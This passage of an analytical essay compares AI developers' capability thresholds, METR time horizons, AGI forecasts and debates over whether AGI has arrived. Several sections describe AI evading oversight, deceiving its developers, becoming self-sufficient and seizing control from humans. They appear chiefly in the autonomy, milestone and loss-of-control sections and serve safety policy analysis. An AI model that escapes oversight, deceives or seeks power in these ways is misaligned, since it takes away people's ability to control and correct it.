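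In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so. It calls this minimum a critical capability level. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, so they also need a test that stands in for it, and they have to decide what result counts as reaching the level. When a model gets that result, a safety response is due.

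Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has all of these links. The table follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Link | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Path to harm | AI speeds up AI research so much that the other dangers in the policy develop very quickly |
| Ability | Fully automating, or dramatically accelerating, the work of large, top-tier research teams |
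| Test | A comparison of the models with Anthropic's own research staff, and of the current pace of AI progress with the earlier pace |
| Score | The models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| Response | Stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, checks on the models' behavior, and published risk reports that an outside expert reviews |

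To explain the doubling, Anthropic supposes that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together multiply the effective scale of training by 9. Two such years would multiply it by 81, so the pace of progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold increase. A 27-fold increase would be only one and a half years' worth of progress.

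If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach a combined 81-fold gain. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress, so automated research would have to make algorithms improve three times as fast just to double the overall pace.

An earlier version of the policy spoke of AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The company now says explicitly that it means the pace of progress, which won't necessarily double when productivity does. The current wording also rules out some false alarms. The pace has to be double the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research, and a doubling that came only from buying more chips wouldn't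 count.

The threshold is fairly exact, but there is no exact test for whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show this, and no single instrument measures the pace of AI progress. Applying the threshold therefore takes judgment, as applying a definition of AGI does. Still, people who disagree about the threshold can identify what they disagree about, such as whether AI could do the work of the company's engineers or whether last year's gains were closer to 27-fold or 81-fold, and evidence can change their minds.

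Anthropic also separates how it plans to respond from how it thinks every leading developer should respond. It recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its own employees, including the chief executive, and even attackers backed by the most capable states couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard without regard to what its competitors do.

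Safeguards take time to build, so developers need some warning. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 70 percent of the steps in a simulated attack, and models have been gaining about 15 points between assessments. The alert should then go off at 55 percent or lower. If the gains grow to 25 points, it should go off at 45 percent. An alert doesn't automatically trigger safeguards. If the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the test was too easy, but otherwise the change mainly makes things easier for the company.

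A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. Google DeepMind therefore tries to give models the extra software and computing power that an attacker might add. AI research is an exception, because the company doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into it than Google does. For the AI research threshold, the company can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

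### Self-improvement

Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research differ from Anthropic's. A model reaches DeepMind's acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and the pace of progress has risen substantially above historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI, at about the same cost.

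Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds are not interchangeable, and neither are definitions of AGI, but it is much easier to see where the thresholds differ. If AI could do all of a company's research for three times what the staff cost, that would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google DeepMind's, which calls for "approximately comparable" costs. If AI progress became 1.7 times as fast, Google DeepMind might call that substantial, but it would fall short of the doubling that Anthropic requires.

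The two companies' thresholds also differ in timing. Anthropic can act when it expects progress to double. Google DeepMind's acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so Google DeepMind depends on its alerts to prepare in time.

Google DeepMind also recommends different protection at each threshold. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without its safeguards. On the research organization RAND's scale of security for weights, Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for the acceleration threshold and level 4 for the automation threshold. Level 4 may include isolating the weights and hardening data centers further. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's working methods, so stolen weights alone would be less useful. With fully automated research, a thief who had enough computing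 power could soon build something much more capable. "AGI" could cover both situations, so a security team couldn't use the term to decide which level to prepare for.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has High and Critical levels, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. According to The Decoder, the framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This rule is sensible for self-improvement because a model can speed up research without leaving the company.

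The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* identifies gaps in the framework's Critical level. The level refers to a "superhuman research-scientist", but the framework doesn't say how this would differ from existing AI, which already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks. Nor does it define which safeguards would be good enough at that level. A threshold with these gaps shares some of the faults of "AGI", because people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a response was due. The critique also calls for outside evaluators to decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

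Assessing the abilities separately has already proved useful in one case. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Yet a METR study in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both findings could be true, since AI can greatly speed up a research team without replacing it. Someone who asked only whether Anthropic had built AGI could easily miss such a speedup.

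### Biological, chemical and cyber dangers

Anthropic defines its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons by whom a model could help. One applies to models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Another applies to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs that would ordinarily have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to create something with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses the second threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist.

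Both thresholds compare AI with people, as most definitions of AGI do, but Anthropic specifies which people and which job, so nobody has to decide what "human-level" means in general. Each threshold also has its own response. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic promises to keep filters that are hard to get around, controls on who can bypass them, and security against theft. For new weapons, it promises to extend protections at least this strong to more uses of its models and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes an attacker might take.

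Google DeepMind defines its critical level for these weapons, and for radiological and nuclear ones, by "uplift", the extra help a model gives. A model reaches this level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add "expected harm at severe scale". A lower level covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

The amount of uplift depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Suppose an amateur had a 1 percent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2023, and each of the next six models added one percentage point. An evaluator who compared each model only with the one before would see six small increases and might never raise an alarm, even though the last model makes success seven times as likely as it was in 2023.

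The moving comparison returns later, however, when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, because it may consider what other public models already offer. If a rival's equally capable model is already public with weak safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

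For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind again asks whether a model adds expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack from 1 percent to 3 percent, it would add $1 billion a year in expected harm. The level's definition gives no figure, so evaluators have to judge how much added harm counts as severe. The company recommends less security for cyberattack capabilities than for AI research, partly because defenders can use AI too and tighter security would slow innovation.

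OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyber capabilities. It then announced that, based on test results and expert opinion, it could no longer rule out a Critical rating. This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever says a model is safe, so the company can respond before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. People who announce AGI, by contrast, usually have to show that a system can do something.

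### Autonomy and the time horizon

Autonomy is the hardest of the three families to turn into a threshold. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's revised framework put autonomous replication, meaning AI that copies itself and keeps itself running, in a separate group for risks that researchers don't yet understand or can't yet test well. Google DeepMind instead tracks whether a model can notice relevant facts about its own situation and get around basic oversight, two abilities it would need to escape control. A model reaches the threshold when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards.

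Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, depends on both what a system can do and how it is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a "moderate capacity" to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. The same model could be below this threshold while it answered customers' questions and above it once the company let it help train its successor. A definition of AGI based on ability alone wouldn't distinguish between these two cases.

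The best-known measure in this area is METR's time horizon, which states how difficult a task an AI can do in terms of how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no such times, a researcher makes an estimate. The AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

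*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The slope, *β*, controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of *t*. When *t* equals *h*, *t/h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 11 hours and 59 minutes, or about 12 hours. With an illustrative slope of 0.6, the formula gives an 80 percent chance of success on a task one tenth as long (72 minutes), because (0.1)^0.6 is about 0.25 and 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.8. It also gives 20 percent for a 120-hour task, but METR's suite then had no tasks over 30 hours, so no data supported a prediction at that length.

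An 80 percent horizon can therefore be far shorter than a 50 percent one, so the choice of reliability level can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's first policy referred to "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" in its test of autonomy. With the slope above, Opus 4.6 would be past that whole range at 50 percent reliability and below it at 80 percent. The right reliability level depends on how the harm would happen. A hacker who can try a hundred times without getting caught needs only one success, but an AI that has to hide from its overseers for months can't make many mistakes.

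People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do anything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are mostly technical and have clear criteria for success, and the people who set the times start without background knowledge, as a new employee would. Success is uneven even on these tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

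The estimates also become uncertain as models outgrow the tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

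Better performance on easy tasks can even lower a model's 50 percent horizon. METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

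The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error is tolerable for forecasting but a bigger problem for a threshold set at a fixed number of hours. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports, it would move the date of crossing the threshold by about five months in either direction.

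Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale aren't equal increases in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

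In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented an update in November. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress has remained fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Choosing a research direction isn't such a task, so a long time horizon on coding is weak evidence that AI could take over a whole research program.

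A time horizon covers only the test and the score, which are the middle of the chain. To make it a threshold, someone would have to argue that AI with a certain horizon, on certain tasks and at a certain reliability, could cause a particular kind of harm, and then say what developers should do in response.

### Milestones for a change of era

Developers can use thresholds to decide when to act, but people also use "AGI" to predict that the world will become very different after some point. Toner calls this shift a "phase change". The table lists what each of her four milestones could lead to, and adds what one might look for as evidence.

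| Milestone | What it could lead to | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI | The evidence that companies use for their AI research thresholds |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Massive job loss that never reverses | Tests of how fast AI learns unfamiliar work |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that could dispense with humans | AI running power plants, mines and chip factories without human help |
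| AI that is conscious or has moral status for another reason | A radical change in how people should treat AI | No agreed test |

These milestones are less exact than the companies' thresholds, and most don't specify a test or a response. They are still more informative than "AGI" because each includes a reason it would matter, and critics can dispute that reason without first arguing about what counts as general intelligence.

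Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed the milestone of a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep themselves going and grow in number if there were no people left. Many definitions of AGI leave open whether a single system must be able to do everything. Cotra's milestone doesn't require this because it applies to a population, so one group of systems could run mines while another made chips. It also includes the physical work that METR and Google DeepMind leave out of their definitions of AGI. A model that could do every desk job would not meet the milestone if it still needed people to repair its power lines.

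This makes self-sufficiency a good marker for the risk that AI will permanently take control from humans. Until AI is self-sufficient, a system that wanted to survive would have a practical reason to keep people alive and working. But self-sufficiency is a poor marker for when danger begins, because AI could help terrorists long before it could run a chip factory. An AI that tried to take over too early might also kill many people and then fail. A government that waited for self-sufficient AI before requiring any safeguards would have none in place for either danger.

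Toner also quotes Cotra's complaint that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and mean very different things to different people. Toner suggests vivid predictions instead, such as humanity's energy output growing tenfold every year, or probes leaving for other stars at close to the speed of light. She prefers these to economic statistics because people who have studied the question think AI could transform the world without the statistics looking unusual. Such predictions show clearly how much change someone expects, but they can't guide precautions, because by the time they came true it would be far too late to take any.

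### Transformative AI, powerful AI and superintelligence

People sometimes want one word for all of this, and there are several alternatives to "AGI". To check whether a word replaces the concept or only renames it, we can look for a system that fits one term but not the other. A test case could be an AI that discovers how to make very cheap energy and cure most cancers, but can't learn an ordinary office job.

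Under Karnofsky's definition, an AI system could be transformative, changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did, without being AGI under most definitions. "Transformative AI" can therefore replace "AGI" with a term based on consequences instead of breadth of ability. It suits forecasts better than safety triggers, because nobody can test a new model for effects that large, and by the time economists could see them in their data, the AI responsible would have been in use for years.

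"Powerful AI" is closer to a new name for AGI. When Dario Amodei used the term in 2024, he meant, roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do remotely at a computer. The imaginary energy and cancer researcher isn't broad enough to meet this description or most definitions of AGI. Amodei's description sets a higher human standard than many definitions, and a new name can avoid the associations that "AGI" has picked up. But people would still have to decide which fields are relevant and how many count as "most".

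Like AGI, "superintelligence" refers to broad ability, but at a higher level. Toner defines it as AI that is far smarter than humans "in most or all ways". That phrase is ambiguous in the same way as "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. A company that promised to take precautions before building superintelligence would eventually face the same argument over what the word covers, when its models were more capable.

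## Does the loose meaning distort forecasts and decisions?

A vague word harms risk assessment only if it makes people's forecasts or decisions worse. Surveys of AI researchers, published forecasts and the public quarrel over GPT-6 Astra give some evidence on whether "AGI" has done this.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. The survey went to more than 18,000 researchers, and 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Most respondents got one of two questions, chosen at random, about when machines would surpass people at everything.

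One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Respondents attached probabilities to years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent, along with results from two earlier surveys in the series.

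| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Taken literally, the two sets of answers are inconsistent. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap appears in more than one year's sample. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reported it from the 2016 survey, which had only 352 respondents.

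The gap is also large enough to affect plans. A government that prepares for anything with a 10 percent chance of happening would have had until 2027 based on the answers to the first question, and until 2037 based on the answers to the second.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produced different forecasts, and the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" is only one possible cause. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through examples may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or estimated when AI would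 be adopted despite instructions not to. Definitions of AGI also differ on whether they include physical work and whether they require adoption.

Even the format of the question changed researchers' forecasts a lot. Those asked for the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave both formats equal weight throughout, so the format can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, but it shows that researchers' dates can easily shift for reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

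Neither question used the term "AGI", and both came with a definition, so the survey can't show how much harm the word does. It does show that experts can give very different dates for what looks like the same event, even after someone has defined it for them. Collecting "AGI" dates without a definition is therefore risky, but adding a definition may not solve the problem. Individual forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would exist varied widely, yet only 10 percent of respondents believed they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

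The 2023 dates of 2047 and 2116 are too old to use as current forecasts. Respondents that year thought AI would need about 27 years to become able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says that an internal model generated the proof and that the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a newer survey, conducted by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. That result concerns the route to AGI, so it can't replace the 2023 dates.

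Sometimes forecasts give different dates for AGI because they refer to different events. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it would be able to do 99 percent. These answers are consistent, because the last tasks may be the hardest. But two people who accepted them could give dates for AGI 25 years apart if one used the word for 90 percent and the other for 99 percent.

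### What separate milestones reveal

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives separate dates for separate milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts two of them. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. They gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

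"AGI by about 2028" leaves out the order of events. The forecasters expect the first milestone to come inside an AI company, so it might not show up in the unemployment figures. They also think the most urgent decision comes before that milestone. In their view, companies aren't on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher with human aims, and using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They therefore want developers to pause or slow down now, and a date for TED-AI would be too late to guide that decision.

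The time between milestones matters too. The project's "Automated Coder" is AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains how Eli Lifland adjusted the output of the group's forecasting model in January 2026. He moved the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, but moved TED-AI about a year and a half earlier because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. These changes shortened the time between the two milestones by about three years. Someone shown only his "AGI" date would have learned that he expected it sooner than the model's forecast, but not that he also expected less time to respond once AI had automated coding.

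Others disagree with Lifland in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A commenter on the GreaterWrong copy of the update expected automated coding a little sooner than Lifland but TED-AI later. If the commenter had given only a single AGI date, they would simply have looked more cautious than Lifland.

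Specific forecasts are also easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with actual results and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75 percent. The result depends somewhat on how one combines the predictions, but a forecast that gives only a date for AGI can't be checked this way until that date has passed.

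Milestones can become vague too. The November update also describes TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. An AI could do all such work without beating the best living mathematicians, and plumbing is a task but not white-collar work. In August, the AI Futures Project had specified "cognitive" tasks and required AI only to match the top experts.

The group's chart of Kokotajlo's "AGI" medians since 2018 has a bigger problem of this kind. His median falls from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November 2020. The project calculated the first figure from a probability he gave for high-level machine intelligence, but took the second from a remark about when humanity would pass a "point of no return". That point could come well before AI can do everything, so part of the 20-year drop may be due to the change of question. The project gives its source for each entry and marks some conversions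 as rough, but a reader without those notes would think the whole line showed one person changing his mind about one event.

The faster AI improves, the less an unclear threshold shifts a forecast date. One method in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies from about $20 billion a year, multiplying it by about 4.1 each year. Revenue would then reach $100 trillion a year, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group notes that it is unclear what revenue would count as AGI. But choosing $10 trillion instead would make the date only about 20 months earlier, because revenue growing at that rate increases tenfold in that time. If the forecasts of November 2026 are right, AI may likewise pass many definitions of AGI within a year or two. People who define AGI differently would then misjudge each other's dates by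 much less than the 2023 survey suggests, though they might still prepare for the wrong danger.

### Has AGI arrived?

By September 2026 several prominent people had said that AGI was already here. The economist Tyler Cowen said so about OpenAI's o3 in 2025. In February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, answered yes. Brockman and Huang then made their claims about Astra.

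Chen and colleagues make the most careful case of these in their Nature comment. They begin with Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass as human in conversation, and argue that machines now show the flexible, general competence that Turing was asking about. They assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does, which they consider coherent but too far from what most people are debating. They also object to skeptics who respond to each new AI achievement by predicting failure at the next step. That objection is fair when skeptics keep moving the standard, but it doesn't apply to those who set a higher one at the start.

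Much of the opposition does not depend on test results. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing AI with an individual person is a mistake. They could accept all the evidence in the Nature comment and still reject its conclusion. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that she didn't believe Astra was AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by. If she is right about the definition, though, denying that Astra is AGI has as little support as claiming that it is.

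Other critics make testable claims. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the same magazine he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Early in 2026, Todd said AI was not AGI, partly because models couldn't manage projects lasting more than a couple of days and often failed at simple web navigation. Brockman said in September that Astra could move through web pages "often at superhuman speed", so AI may have closed one of those gaps within months. But Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, reports that a San Francisco shop run by an AI on its own lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without proper thought.

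But new facts often don't settle the argument. When Milan, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed Cowen's claim about o3 in 2025, a commenter called the claim absurd and said AGI would need to reach human level on ARC-AGI-2 or its planned successor, though that alone wouldn't be enough. AGI Society reports that Astra has since finished 96 percent of levels on ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median human baseline. The commenter could accept this result and still deny that Astra is AGI, because they also wanted AI that could replace a journalist or paralegal with no more supervision than a person would need.

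These people therefore disagree mostly about how much the term AGI requires, and little about published test scores. They also disagree about whether AI can do long, ordinary work reliably without supervision and, if not, how soon it will. This factual disagreement is smaller but more useful for assessing risk. People who draw the line for AGI in different places can keep arguing however capable AI becomes, so their quarrel isn't a sign that AGI hasn't arrived. Huxiu treats it as one, reasoning that people would stop arguing once AI had really crossed the line.

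Even OpenAI's leaders gave different accounts of the company's progress toward AGI. Huxiu found that one executive expected AGI by the end of the year, another put progress at 80 percent, and Brockman called AGI a spiritual concept. According to Information Age, Sam Altman called it an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made more of the dispute factual. They chose ten quite different tasks in advance and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited these tasks when he answered Huang. People can still reject the list, but they have to do so openly, and both sides can see how many tasks a system has completed.

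### What the public and policymakers understand

There is very little evidence about what people outside the field think "AGI" means. Todd's figures suggest that most of the public doesn't know what the letters stand for, but someone can know that and still misunderstand the idea, or understand the idea without knowing the letters. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that a focus on imminent AGI could confuse people about AI and hide the effects it already has. This is an informed opinion, but confirming it would require a study of what people believe after hearing that AGI is imminent.

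News coverage offers more direct evidence of confusion. Voss wrote in October 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. According to the AI Futures Project's own record, his median was December 2030 that January and 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. Less than a month after Voss's article appeared, Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027.

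The project had already corrected similar errors in several newspapers. Some reporters compared the single most likely year in an old forecast with the median of a new one, although the median usually falls later than the most likely year. Some also mistook the default settings on the project's website, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's view. The word "AGI" didn't cause either mistake, since a reporter could have made both while writing about the Automated Coder.

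Policymakers have received at least one forecast that avoided the term "AGI". In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and listed what such a system could do, much as Amodei had. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned the description into something people could check and gave reasons for doubting the date. An official could have questioned the forecast in the same way. But Redwood's title replaced "powerful AI" with "AGI", so an official who read only the title would not have seen the list.

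There is little evidence that the term "AGI" has led anyone to make a bad decision about risk. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is the clearest case of the term causing trouble, but that case was about money. The term was very prominent at Astra's launch, but the main safety decisions didn't depend on it. Fried reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing because of the model's cyber abilities, and that it limited the strongest of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Bad examples may be scarce partly because people with specific safety decisions to make already use more specific terms.

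The loose meaning could also cause harm that is hard to detect. A legislator might ignore a bill on AI security because "AGI" made them picture a conscious robot, and leave no record of the reason. Researchers could test for this by giving officials the same forecast in two versions, one that uses "AGI" and one that describes the ability instead, and comparing which precautions they choose.

### The case for blaming careless use

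Forecasters can always define what they mean by AGI. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster defined it as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, then gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027. A reader who wanted to bet against the forecast asked for a definition of "knowledge work" and for new jobs to also count. The reader also argued that if AGI might arrive so soon, the forecaster should be willing to bet that employment would start to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But employers might take years to hand a job over to AI that can already do it.

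The definition left some questions open, but it helped two strangers find out which ones they still needed to settle. If the forecaster had said only "AGI", they might have argued about whether AI was really intelligent. This supports the view that the fault lies in how people use the word. Milan noticed that careless use is common, though. He wrote that people now say AGI isn't well specified and then discuss AGI timelines anyway.

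Stating a definition each time works best when the people who need the forecast also see the definition. Bettors read it because they have money at stake, but newspaper readers often don't see it, since a headline has room for "AGI" and a year but not for "AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". A forecaster who expects to be quoted in headlines has a reason to choose a phrase that makes sense without a definition, such as "AI that can replace AI researchers".

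Defining terms carefully doesn't make a forecast's other assumptions clear. The AI Futures Project had defined every milestone, but in August 2026 it admitted that it hadn't been clear about what its dates assumed. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The project now states that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

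## Does the danger come from generality or from particular abilities?

A company that replaces "AGI" with a list of thresholds assumes that the list covers what people feared about AGI. That assumption holds if every route to catastrophe depends on a few abilities that evaluators can name and test. But if breadth itself is dangerous, a system could stay below every threshold and still do enormous harm.

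### Two theses

According to the generality thesis, a system that can plan and learn across many domains is dangerous in a way that a list of its skills doesn't capture. It can combine skills, reach a goal in ways nobody listed, and keep pursuing the goal when people try to stop it. The thesis implies that evaluators who check skills one at a time will underestimate the danger of a broad system. It doesn't imply that narrow systems are safe or that every broad system will do harm.

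*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several arguments of this kind. Aguirre describes an "AGI danger zone" where high autonomy, generality and intelligence combine. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and are aware of their strategic situation. These conditions don't mention breadth, so a system with large gaps in its abilities could meet them. Not everyone who fears that AI will seek power thinks it must first match humans at everything.

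The rival view is that each path to catastrophe depends on a few identifiable abilities, and that AI can gain these before any system deserves to be called AGI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could lose adequate control of AI that doesn't surpass them in every cognitive domain. More limited systems can be hard to control if companies deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. People who deliberately misuse AI supply the plan themselves, so the system may need very little autonomy.

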